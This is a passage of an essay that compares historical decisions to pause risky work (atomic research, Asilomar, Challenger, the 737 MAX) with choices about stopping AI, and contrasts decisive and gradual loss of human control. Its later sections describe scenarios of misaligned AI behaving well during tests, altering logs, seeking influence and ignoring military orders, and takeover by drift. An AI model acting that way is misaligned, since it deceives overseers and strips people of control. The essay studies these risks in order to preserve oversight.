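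Breit's system came after one important leak, but Szilard and his colleagues had already persuaded some physicists to hold back their results. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and reluctantly kept the figure secret. German scientists later got a wrong measurement of carbon's absorption and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the physicists continued their research while withholding the results, so the episode is better evidence about secrecy than about pausing.

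### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether a nuclear explosion could set the air on fire. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that fusion might heat the surrounding air enough to continue the reaction. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem seriously enough to travel to see Arthur Compton, who ran the reactor work in Chicago. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely.

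The question depends on whether hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. Physicists expressed this as a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

A fusion reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen would die out if it always lost energy faster than it produced it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller calculated the ratio of loss to production in a secret Los Alamos report in August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated it from the size of the nuclei and made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They found that losses always exceeded production, though the margin was smaller at very high temperatures. They still wanted more research because their argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

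Wiescher and Langanke argue in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) that without measurements of the fusion reaction, physicists could not call ignition impossible before the test. In the early 1950s, scientists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction with a new accelerator and found that fusion was even less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. One of them later recalled that, for security reasons, nobody had told him directly why the government wanted the data.

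Bethe remembered much less doubt. In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said that the matter was completely clear before the test. In a March 1946 magazine article, however, he had called public concern "very well taken" and in need of detailed study (Bethe, 1946). He may have meant only that the question deserved an answer, but the interview makes it sound more settled than it probably felt in 1942.

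The best-known number in the story comes from a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, in which Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe rejected the number and the idea that the question was a matter of probability. He said that Buck had misunderstood Compton, who had never seen Bethe's calculations.

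Someone else therefore reported the three-in-a-million threshold 14 years after the test, and no surviving calculation supports it. It would also be hard to show that any calculation was reliable enough to meet such a threshold. Suppose there was a one in 1,000 chance that the physicists had made a serious mistake, and a 1% chance of ignition if they had. The overall risk would then have been ten in a million, even if their calculations had given a risk of zero.

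Compton and Oppenheimer had time to investigate without stopping the project because Teller raised the danger three years before anyone had a bomb to test. If the calculations had shown a real danger, stopping would have meant risking a German bomb, though Buck quotes Compton as preferring even Nazi slavery to the end of humanity. As far as the surviving accounts show, no one ever held a formal vote on the risk. Most of the physicists became satisfied about it at different times, and the project continued.

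### What Truman decided in 1945

In the usual account of Hiroshima, one person made the decision. The U.S. Army states in its official history that President Truman decided to use the bomb and that nobody ever doubted it.

On 25 July 1945, General Thomas Handy, the acting Army chief of staff, gave General Carl Spaatz the written order to drop the first atomic bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki after about 3 August, when the weather allowed, and to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. The Department of Energy, in *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)*, notes that Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Army chief of staff George Marshall had approved the order, and assumes that Truman gave the ultimate authorisation.

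Malloy points out in *Four Days in May* (2009) that Truman never signed this or any other order to use the bomb, though he thinks officials almost certainly discussed this one with Truman. But the historian Alex Wellerstein says in an interview with Thomas (2026), *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history*, that he has seen no evidence from the time that Truman even saw the order.

Malloy also finds no evidence that any senior American official considered whether to use the bomb. Officials argued about how, where and when to use it. By December 1944, the head of ordnance at Los Alamos was interested only in which Japanese city would come first. In April 1945, a committee of scientists and air force officers decided to look for urban areas at least three miles across.

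Secrecy kept one alternative out of these discussions. On 29 May, the acting Secretary of State, Joseph Grew, wanted to tell Japan that it could keep its emperor, which he thought would make surrender much more likely. Stimson sympathised but postponed the question. He wrote in his diary that the meeting was awkward because he couldn't mention the bomb in front of some of those present. He expected to return to surrender terms later, but Malloy argues that this became much harder once officials had made the military and technical choices of the next few days.

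Leslie Groves, the general who ran the atomic bomb project, described Truman's role as "one of noninterference". Wellerstein, in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, agrees and adds that Truman probably misunderstood the plan he didn't interfere with. Stimson had persuaded him to spare the city of Kyoto. Wellerstein thinks Truman believed this meant bombing a military base instead of a city, and learned that Hiroshima was a city only on 8 August, two days after the attack. He also thinks Truman had no warning of the second bomb.

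This theory relies heavily on Truman's journal, in which he wrote that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein takes the entry as an honest record of what Truman believed. A sceptic could read it as a president reassuring himself, and Wellerstein told Thomas that he doesn't expect a final answer to such questions. The less surprising part of his argument has wider support. The National Security Archive (2017) concludes that Truman claimed more responsibility than the records justify, because he had mostly agreed to plans his advisers had already made.

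A clearer decision came on 10 August, when Groves reported that a third bomb might be ready in about a week and Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to use it without the President's express authority. Wellerstein (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, quotes a cabinet member's diary in which Truman says he has stopped the bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people is too horrible. The bombing, which until then would have continued unless someone intervened, now required Truman's order.

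### The pause on recombinant DNA

Around 1970, biologists began learning to join DNA from different species, making what is called recombinant DNA, and copy it inside bacteria. In 1971, Paul Berg of Stanford described his plans at a summer school in Sicily. About 80 people there stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried that genes from a tumour virus might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he put off the work.

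By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put new antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*. A year later, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. They asked only for care with a third type.

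The 11 signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the pause to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading, and they asked for an international meeting early the next year. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that Boyer and Cohen signed too, although they weren't on the committee planning that meeting. They were among the scientists with the most work to lose, so their signatures probably made it easier for competitors to comply.

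Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the pause. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They agreed, though not unanimously, that research should resume under strict guidelines. *Trust in Science* describes the result as a refinement and partial lifting of the ban.

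The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in America, published detailed rules in July 1976. Riskier experiments needed stronger physical barriers, from ordinary laboratory practice at level P1 to airlocks and showers at P4. Some also had to use weakened bacteria, only about one in 100 million of which was expected to survive outside the laboratory. Because ten billion of these bacteria could still leave about 100 survivors, the rules required physical barriers as well. The NIH could withhold funding from anyone who broke the rules.

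The pause shows that scientists will sometimes stop promising work before anyone has been hurt. Within a few years, researchers concluded that the dangers were minimal, so there was probably no disaster to prevent, and the pause can't be used as evidence that stopping prevents one.

### Arkhipov and Petrov

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow, and the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, described the scene about 40 years later. In his account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, but calmed down after talking with the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade. The submarine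 then surfaced.

Arkhipov may well have been the calmest and most influential person in the conversation, but nobody knows whether Savitsky would have fired without him, or whether one nuclear torpedo would have started a wider war. In popular versions, Arkhipov alone refused to approve a launch and so saved the world. Orlov's account doesn't describe a formal vote with one man dissenting, and other Soviet submarine commanders doubted parts of his account.

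Stanislav Petrov's story is better established, although he had less power than people often suppose. On 26 September 1983, he was in charge of a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellites reported five American missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

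Petrov couldn't launch anything himself. If he had reported the alarm as real, his report would have gone to officers who could wait for radar, and then to political leaders, who would have had to order retaliation. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations argued that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could have started a nuclear war based on one warning system. But the mission had a motive to make Soviet procedures look safe, and Soviet leaders in 1983 were unusually afraid of an American attack. Petrov's judgement removed one source of danger, though it may not have been the last chance to avoid war.

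His doubts were also reasonable given how rare a surprise attack would be. Suppose the chance of an attack that night was one in a million, the chance of a false alarm was one in 1,000, and the system was certain to detect a real attack. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack would still be only about 0.1%. An AI company that finds warning signs in a model can't dismiss them so easily, because nobody has good reason to think misalignment is that rare.

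The two officers also faced a different choice from the committee in *AI 2027*. The disaster the officers feared would have required someone to act, so they could help prevent it by waiting, whereas OpenBrain's model keeps working while people wait.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because two rubber seals, called O-rings, had failed in the cold.

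The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. That launch had produced some of the worst seal damage so far, and the forecast was now below freezing. NASA officials challenged the evidence. One said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the company's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The officials with final authority never heard about the dispute.

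The Rogers Commission, which investigated for the President, found that the engineers' evidence was stronger than it had looked that night. The discussion had focused on flights with damaged seals, some of them in warm weather, and left out most of the flights without damage. Seals were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all four colder flights.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces the disaster to choices made years earlier. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. After it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers studied the damage, decided that the O-rings had enough margin, and classified the risk as acceptable. When later flights produced more damage, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. People get used to departures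 from the original standard because each one resembles an earlier one that did no harm.

A run of successes made this easier. Challenger's last launch was the 25th shuttle mission. If every mission had a 4% chance of disaster, the first 24 would still have had a 38% chance of all succeeding. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that some engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000.

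Vaughan thinks the managers mostly followed NASA's rules, which required numerical evidence for technical claims. The engineers had photographs of soot and a strong suspicion about cold weather, but couldn't give a precise temperature at which the seals would fail. She rejects the popular explanation that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

Her account explains why so many competent people accepted the damage, but not all of them did. Six months before the disaster, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that the seals could cause a loss of life. The managers still had a choice on the evening before the launch, when a group of engineers asked them to stop, but the earlier decisions to accept the damage made it easier to refuse.

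Waiting for warmer weather might have delayed the launch only briefly. But accepting a 53°F limit would also have implied that some earlier plans were unsafe, and might have restricted launches every winter. NASA's officials were partly resisting this new rule, so stopping looked worse to them than missing one launch.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610. The aircraft crashed near Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board.

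In November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines how pilots should respond to the problem, and Boeing began work on new software. On 3 December, FAA staff completed an analysis that projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. The aircraft kept flying, and on 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a similar failure, killing 157 people. The public learned of the projection only in December 2019, when a committee of the House of Representatives released it.

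The estimate of 15 crashes was a weaker reason to ground the aircraft than it sounds, because it covered several decades and a future fleet of about 4,800. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. About 300 were flying in the four and a half months between the two crashes, so at that rate the chance of a second crash in those months was about 1%.

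An official who believed the analysis could therefore expect new software to arrive in time. But the Lion Air crash had happened within 18 months of the aircraft entering service, when airlines had far fewer of them, which already suggested a much higher crash rate than projected. The second crash made the projection look badly wrong. The FAA had also relied on pilots to recognise the fault and respond correctly under extreme pressure.

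Grounding the 737 MAX after a single crash would have been expensive for Boeing and its customers, and it would have required the FAA to act against a major American manufacturer. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and Europe followed a day later. The FAA waited until 13 March 2019, when new tracking data and evidence from the crash site linked the two accidents. American airlines could not fly passengers in the aircraft again until late 2020, after Boeing changed the software and regulators approved new training.

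### What made stopping more likely

| Case | Who could decide | Evidence of danger | Cost of stopping | One decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939–40 | Any laboratory in 1939, and mainly journal editors and Breit's committee by mid-1940 | A chain reaction looked possible, but a bomb seemed distant | Credit, funding and the custom of open science | No, many groups had to agree |
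| Ignition of the atmosphere, 1942–46 | A few senior physicists | Calculations without measured reaction rates | Possibly a German bomb first | No, doubts faded over several years |
| Atomic bombing, 1945 | Truman, Stimson, Marshall and Groves | The bomb's power was clear, but Truman may have misunderstood the target | Possibly a longer war | No before Hiroshima, but Truman's stop order was close to one |
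| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small research community, most of it in America funded by one agency | A plausible hazard with very little data | Months of delay for two types of experiment | One public call, then a choice by each laboratory |
| B-59, 1962 | The captain, after talking with two senior officers | Explosions nearby and no contact with Moscow | Surfacing among hostile ships | Unclear, because accounts differ |
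| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | Soviet leaders, advised by officers including Petrov | One satellite system reporting five missiles | Less time to retaliate if the attack was real | No, Petrov's report was one step |
| Challenger, 1986 | Thiokol's managers and NASA officials | Seal damage, especially in cold weather | A delay, and perhaps a limit on winter launches | A final choice after years of accepting damage |
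| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | The FAA, foreign regulators, Boeing and airlines | One crash and a projection of about 15 more | Grounding hundreds of aircraft | No, the aircraft stayed in service week after week |

In three of the cases, the same people or institution first failed to stop and later did, so comparing their two decisions is more useful than comparing a physicist with an airline regulator. American physicists failed to keep fission secret in 1939 but largely succeeded in 1940. Truman let the first two atomic bombings proceed and then stopped the third. The FAA left the 737 MAX in service after one crash and grounded it after a second.

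In each case, new evidence or a shock had made the danger harder to dismiss. Germany was defeating France when Breit organised his committee, Truman had learned what the bombs did, and a second aircraft had crashed. Two of these shocks, the bombings and the crash, were the kind of disaster that stopping was meant to prevent. People might not survive an AI takeover, so waiting for such a disaster before stopping is a poor plan.

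The physicists' second attempt also needed fewer people to cooperate. Breit could control most American publications through a few editors, whereas Szilard had needed physicists in Paris to agree. The NIH's funding gave it similar influence over biologists. In AI, chipmakers and the owners of large datacentres may be the closest equivalent, because a developer can't train a frontier model without them.

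Concentrating a decision in a few people helps only if they also hear the evidence and care about the danger. Four Thiokol managers approved the Challenger launch, and a larger group that included the engineers would probably have refused.

Berg and his colleagues limited what scientists had to give up by asking them to stop two types of experiment instead of all genetic research. They also set a date for discussing how to resume. Biologists who joined the pause could expect it to end, and could see that their main competitors had joined too. Szilard's telegram to Paris proposed delaying publication until the danger had passed, but there was no agreed test for when that would be. Joliot had more reason than the biologists to fear losing his lead for nothing.

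The Challenger launch could have waited for warmer weather, but besides taking time and money, a delay would have called earlier decisions into question. An AI company might likewise find it harder to pause a model it has already declared safe than a new one, even if the delay is the same.

What happens when nobody decides also matters. Under the July 1945 order, crews could drop more bombs without asking Truman again, but after 10 August they needed his approval. A company could make a similar change by requiring fresh approval each month for a powerful model's internal use. Internal use would then stop if the committee didn't reach a decision. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms, adopted after its pauses in 2026, works similarly.

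### Where the analogies fail

Historians and journalists tend to write more about disasters and narrow escapes than about engineers who delayed a launch to replace a part and launched safely a week later. NASA had postponed many shuttle launches before Challenger, so an account of that one launch makes caution look rarer than it was. Eight famous cases therefore can't show how often people stop, or how much each condition matters.

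The peaceful endings of the 1962 and 1983 nuclear crises are also weaker evidence of good judgement than they appear, because nobody would be writing about Petrov if the 1983 alarm had led to a full nuclear war. Even if half of all nuclear crises ended in a world war, historians writing after the first few peaceful ones would have only successes to study.

People's memories change as well. Truman later presented himself as the decider, Compton's threshold comes from Buck's account, and Orlov described the submarine decades after the crisis. The stories people repeat most often also have a clear hero or a memorable number. Documents from the time help check these accounts, but Stimson's diary shows that some of the most important facts were too secret to mention even in a meeting of senior officials.

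The largest difference from AI takeover is that none of these dangers could conceal itself. Nitrogen nuclei behave the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them. The O-rings came back with soot on them after every bad flight, and a better chart would have shown the effect of cold. People did conceal things, as when Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, but investigators could later recover the data and internal messages.

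The conditions that worked for Berg let scientists resume their experiments once they understood the hazard or could contain it. Those conditions would be much harder to use with a misaligned AI because, unlike bacteria, it could deliberately mislead the people studying it. It could behave well during tests, change the logs or help write the report on its own safety. For a model like Agent-4, a clean test result could mean that the danger had passed or that the model had learned what the test measured.

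## Would control be lost by a decision or by drift?

When tests can't settle whether a model is safe, people may keep using it, and give it more to do, without ever deciding to trust it. In *AI 2027*, the outcome depends on a committee's vote, but several researchers expect people to lose control without any such decision.

### How the two views differ

On the decision view, someone has the last chance to stop the AI and chooses not to. On the drift view, people lose control through many small steps, none of which anyone regards as decisive. They delegate a task because the AI does it better, competitors delegate it too to keep up, and after a while nobody remembers doing it any other way.

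Even if people lose control by drift, there must be a last moment when they could have turned back, whether or not anyone noticed it. The decision and drift views disagree about how much depends on a single choice. Suppose the chance of keeping control falls from 80% to 20% over three years. The decision view is right if one vote accounts for 50 of those 60 percentage points. If 60 steps each lower the chance by one point, the last step matters no more than the first, and the drift view is right.

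### Christiano's whimper and bang

In 2019 Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, published *What failure looks like*. The post describes two ways of losing control, which he calls going out "with a whimper" and "with a bang".

In the gradual scenario, people lose control because AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure. A police force wants less crime, for example, but it can measure only reported crime. At first, AI systems that reduce reports also reduce crime. As they try more strategies, they also reduce reports by suppressing complaints and hiding police failures. People notice and forbid the worst tricks, until the systems become too complicated for anyone to understand. The same thing happens with company profits and with laws meant to help voters.

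Christiano thinks there might never be a "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". In his scenario, people really get richer for a while, so well-informed observers can reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a bang", control is lost to AI systems that seek influence. Training could produce such systems by accident, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They behave usefully and look harmless while people can still replace them. Eventually, society depends on so many AI systems that it could not recover if they all failed together, and good behaviour no longer helps them gain influence. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could then start a series of failures. Christiano also describes a quieter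 version, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

The bang therefore has a threshold, but people approach it by delegating gradually. In a later interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the process to handing work to 100 billion employees. Once people have handed over the work, they have no other way to get it done, and the workforce is powerful enough to stop them from taking it back.

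People also can't rely on a warning before this happens. Christiano points out that a society that handles small failures well may never see a medium-sized one, so the next failure it notices could be unrecoverable.

### How people could become unnecessary

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. Economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people's work. If AI can do that work, the second reason no longer holds, even if every AI does exactly what its user asks.

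Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. American consumers' spending equals about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. As AI replaces workers, less money goes to people, and companies have less reason to please them. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision will be slower than its rivals and may lose its customers. Companies and students also stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon, which makes people easier to replace.

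Voters who judge automation by their wages could have little reason to object until late in the process. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones.

Culture has been protected differently, because a community that adopts a sufficiently destructive ideology tends to fail, and the ideology disappears with it. If AIs can create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology can survive without healthy human communities. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example that did little harm. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, and the posts became training data. Later models from other developers would then slip into the same personality after a few lines of prompting, although nobody had decided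 to preserve it.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded mainly by oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens and to give them less say. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would be in a similar position, and if its police and soldiers were automated, it would no longer have to worry about people refusing orders. Elections could continue while politicians asked AIs which laws to pass and how to write them.

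These changes can also reinforce one another. The obvious remedy for lost wages, taxing AI to pay everyone an income, would protect people's standard of living but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Even the AI Futures Project's recommended plan, *AI 2040*, goes through this stage. 80,000 Hours reports that only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37 in the plan, and that Kokotajlo worries about governments losing their incentive to care for citizens who are "just mouths to feed".

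The argument is weakest where it moves from people losing economic importance to people losing political power. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians try hard to please them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries that still need workers and soldiers, as every country so far has. But Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where a country's money comes from if they exist before the change.

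It is also debatable whether the result would be an AI takeover. AI systems would gain lasting control, which few people would want, but people might have agreed to nearly every step towards it.

### Erosion that ends in a collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing the world's resources. An accumulative one starts with many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

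Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. Fake videos have ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People could probably recover from any one of these problems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news or their governments can't organise a response, and riots and wars follow.

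An investigator looking for the decisive moment would pick the cyberattack, although a healthier society might have recovered from it. The story is about collapse, and no AI ends up in charge, but it is relevant to takeover because a weakened society would also find it harder to resist an AI that wanted power.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is much more connected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. A collapse could therefore reach every country, but this doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

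A 2026 critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that Kasirzadeh's account and *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, both combine a gradual loss of human influence with uninterrupted technological progress. This is a serious problem for Kasirzadeh's account, since chip factories need electricity, trade and stable governments, and a society that was losing these might stop improving its AI before it collapsed. The objection has less force against *Gradual Disempowerment*, where the economy can keep growing while people lose their influence over it.

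### Officials who didn't think they made decisions

People who take the steps may not realise they are deciding anything. The sociologist Carol Weiss, in *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), describes interviews with 155 senior officials in American mental health agencies about how they used research. An early version of the interview asked what kinds of decisions they made, but so many officials were uncomfortable with the question that the researchers replaced it with one about the main functions of the job. A great many said they advised, planned, wrote guidelines and drew up budgets, but didn't really decide.

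Part of the reason was that so many people were involved. Federal officials said that Congress made the real decisions, and state officials said they mostly passed money on to local agencies. People in those agencies felt bound by everyone else's rules. Senior officials often received proposals that their staff had already negotiated, and felt they could only approve them.

Policy also grew out of routine. In one of Weiss's examples, a local programme phones a federal agency to ask what to do when too many people want to enrol, and a staff member improvises an answer. Three more cities call with similar questions and get the same answer, which soon becomes policy. Weiss also cites Henry Kissinger's account of the secret bombing of Cambodia. Officials set up false records for a single attack in March 1969, then used the same method for later attacks without making a new decision.

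Weiss calls this process decision accretion. NASA's growing acceptance of damaged seals before Challenger and the momentum behind the atomic bombings of 1945 fit it well. An AI company could easily do the same. An engineer might let an AI agent change unimportant code without review because the usual reviewer is on holiday. Nothing goes wrong, other teams copy the arrangement, and six months later it is the default.

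The officials interviewed may still have had power. Weiss thinks they noticed the limits on their authority more than their influence, partly because months could pass before anything came of a proposal. Some of the people with leverage over AI may likewise be engineers and managers who think they are only doing their jobs.

Weiss contrasts this everyday work with President Kennedy and his advisers debating what to do about Soviet missiles in Cuba. Political scientists would call a time like that a critical juncture, a short period when choices matter more than usual. The period only has to be short relative to how long its effects last, so a juncture could last a year if it shaped the next 50. It can also leave everything as it was, if people decide against change.

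A critical juncture can include hundreds of choices without one decisive vote, and it can change the routines that follow. After the Hugging Face incident and the pauses that followed, OpenAI adopted its rule giving staff 30 minutes to show that a serious alarm is false. That rule could affect many later alarms handled by people who never think of themselves as deciding whether to pause AI development.

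### If a company checks 5% less each month

Suppose a company's staff check everything its AI does, and each month they stop checking 5% of what they still check. After one month they check 95% of the AI's work, and after two months about 90%. After two years they check

0.95²⁴ = 0.29, or 29%

Every one of these cuts could seem reasonable, particularly if the AI had made no serious mistakes in the work that staff were about to stop checking. Refusing one of them achieves very little, but a rule about the rate achieves a great deal:

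| What the company does | Share still checked after two years |
|---|---|
| Cuts checking by 5% every month | 29% |
| Skips one month's cut | 31% |
| Cuts by 2.5% a month | 54% |
| Cuts by 1% a month | 79% |
| Cuts by 5% a month, but never goes below half | 50% |

With a limit of 1% a month, the company would take more than ten years to get down to 29%. If safety is proportional to how much staff check, the limit is worth 32 times as much as stopping one cut. A campaigner with only a 5% chance of winning the limit should still choose to work on that over a guarantee of stopping one cut.

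The share of the AI's work that staff check can fall without anyone deciding to check less. If staff check the same amount every month while the AI's output grows by 5.3% a month, the share they check falls by 5% a month. A rule that only forbids cuts to checking would not prevent this. To keep the share steady, the company would have to hire more people, use trustworthy automatic checks or limit how much work it gives the AI.

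Checks can also get worse. If each remaining check becomes 2% less likely to catch a problem every month, the company's overall chance of catching a problem falls to 18% of its original level after two years. Even with the 1% limit, it falls to 48%. A company therefore needs to measure both how many checks it makes and how well they work.

### Where leverage would lie

If control depends on one decision, the people to persuade are a president, a chief executive or the members of a committee, and the best time is just before they choose. If control is lost by drift, it is better to persuade the people who set default permissions, staffing levels and audit rules. There are more of them, they are less well known, and they can act years before anyone suspects a particular model. In the leverage formula, each small step makes little difference to the outcome, but one rule covers many steps.

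Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risks, with international monitoring of advanced AI and emergency plans, and a network of regulators for accumulative risks. These regulators would watch different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that build up across many banks. The taxonomy in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the work on gradual loss of control outside AI companies, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

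Kulveit and colleagues want to track AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AIs spend without supervision. The last measure would detect a change that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe early in *AI 2027*. They expect most people to refuse at first to let AI agents buy things without approval, then to allow small purchases automatically as the agents become more reliable. A limit of $20 might rise to $200, then $2,000, without any public debate.

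Competition makes such rules hard to keep. A company that checks 79% of its AI's work will have higher costs than a rival that checks 29%, so a limit would last longer if it applied to both. Managers could also gradually weaken the limit by granting repeated exceptions. One remedy is to publish the total number of exceptions and require a named person to approve each one in writing, so that every exception is a conscious decision.

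### Fast drift and hidden thresholds

Fast progress makes drift look more like a decision. Suppose the company in the example moves ten times as fast and makes all 24 cuts in about ten weeks. A committee that froze the cuts for one month would now prevent ten of them, and the company would end the ten weeks still checking 49% of the AI's work, compared with 29% without the freeze. With monthly cuts, the same freeze would have raised the share only to 31%. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano similarly expects that with fast enough progress the same basic problems would arise inside an AI company instead of across the world. OpenBrain's committee oversees progress this fast in *AI 2027*, which is one reason a single vote can matter so much there.

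Slow erosion can also end at a threshold. Suppose a company cuts the share of its AI's work that it checks by two percentage points each month, and people lose control once that share falls below 30%. The 24th cut crosses the threshold by taking the share from 31% to 29%, but skipping any one of the first 23 would also have left it at 31%. Skipping the last cut would delay the loss by only a month unless the company also stopped making cuts.

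In practice, nobody would know where the threshold was. If it were equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, each cut would have a 5% chance of crossing it, provided that no earlier cut had. Over two years, the chance of having crossed it would reach 71%. The manager who crossed it would have the same information as those who made the earlier cuts, and no more reason to hesitate.

*AI 2027* combines a decision with drift. The committee's October vote to continue allows Agent-5 to gain autonomy in stages as people come to trust it. This gradual shift makes the vote very hard to reverse. The story has no second vote at which people knowingly hand over control.

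Keeping control may also take more than one decision. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that developers will probably have to stop and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training with a different design. He warned that some failures become obvious only when it is too late to correct them, so developers may not realize in time that they need to stop.

In interview highlights published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says the proposed deal between America and China would also involve continuing work after a treaty was signed. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, as American and Soviet staff were during the Second World War. America and the Soviet Union had been close to enemies before the war, and the Soviets spied on the atomic bomb project throughout, but the two countries still planned military operations together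 and exchanged supplies.

Such a deal could also fail by drift. Officials might talk less often, inspectors might accept late reports, and each exception would make the next one easier to allow. But a president would first have to decide to start the arrangement.

### Signs of drift in 2026

According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes. The company saw no significant speed-up in its overall progress. People at one leading developer therefore still seem to be closely involved in its work.

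However, one figure can't show how quickly that involvement is changing. If it fell by 5% a month, a company would go from 100% to 88% in about two and a half months, compared with about a year if it fell by 1% a month. DeepMind's figure also counts a change that an engineer carefully redesigned the same as one where the engineer only chose the task. Measuring the percentage again a year later, and separately counting how many changes people read in full, would be much more informative.

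Insiders may also find the trend hard to judge. Even a company that sets a clear threshold can struggle to tell when a gradual process has crossed it. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Anthropic says that it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it bases this on what it expects from future models.

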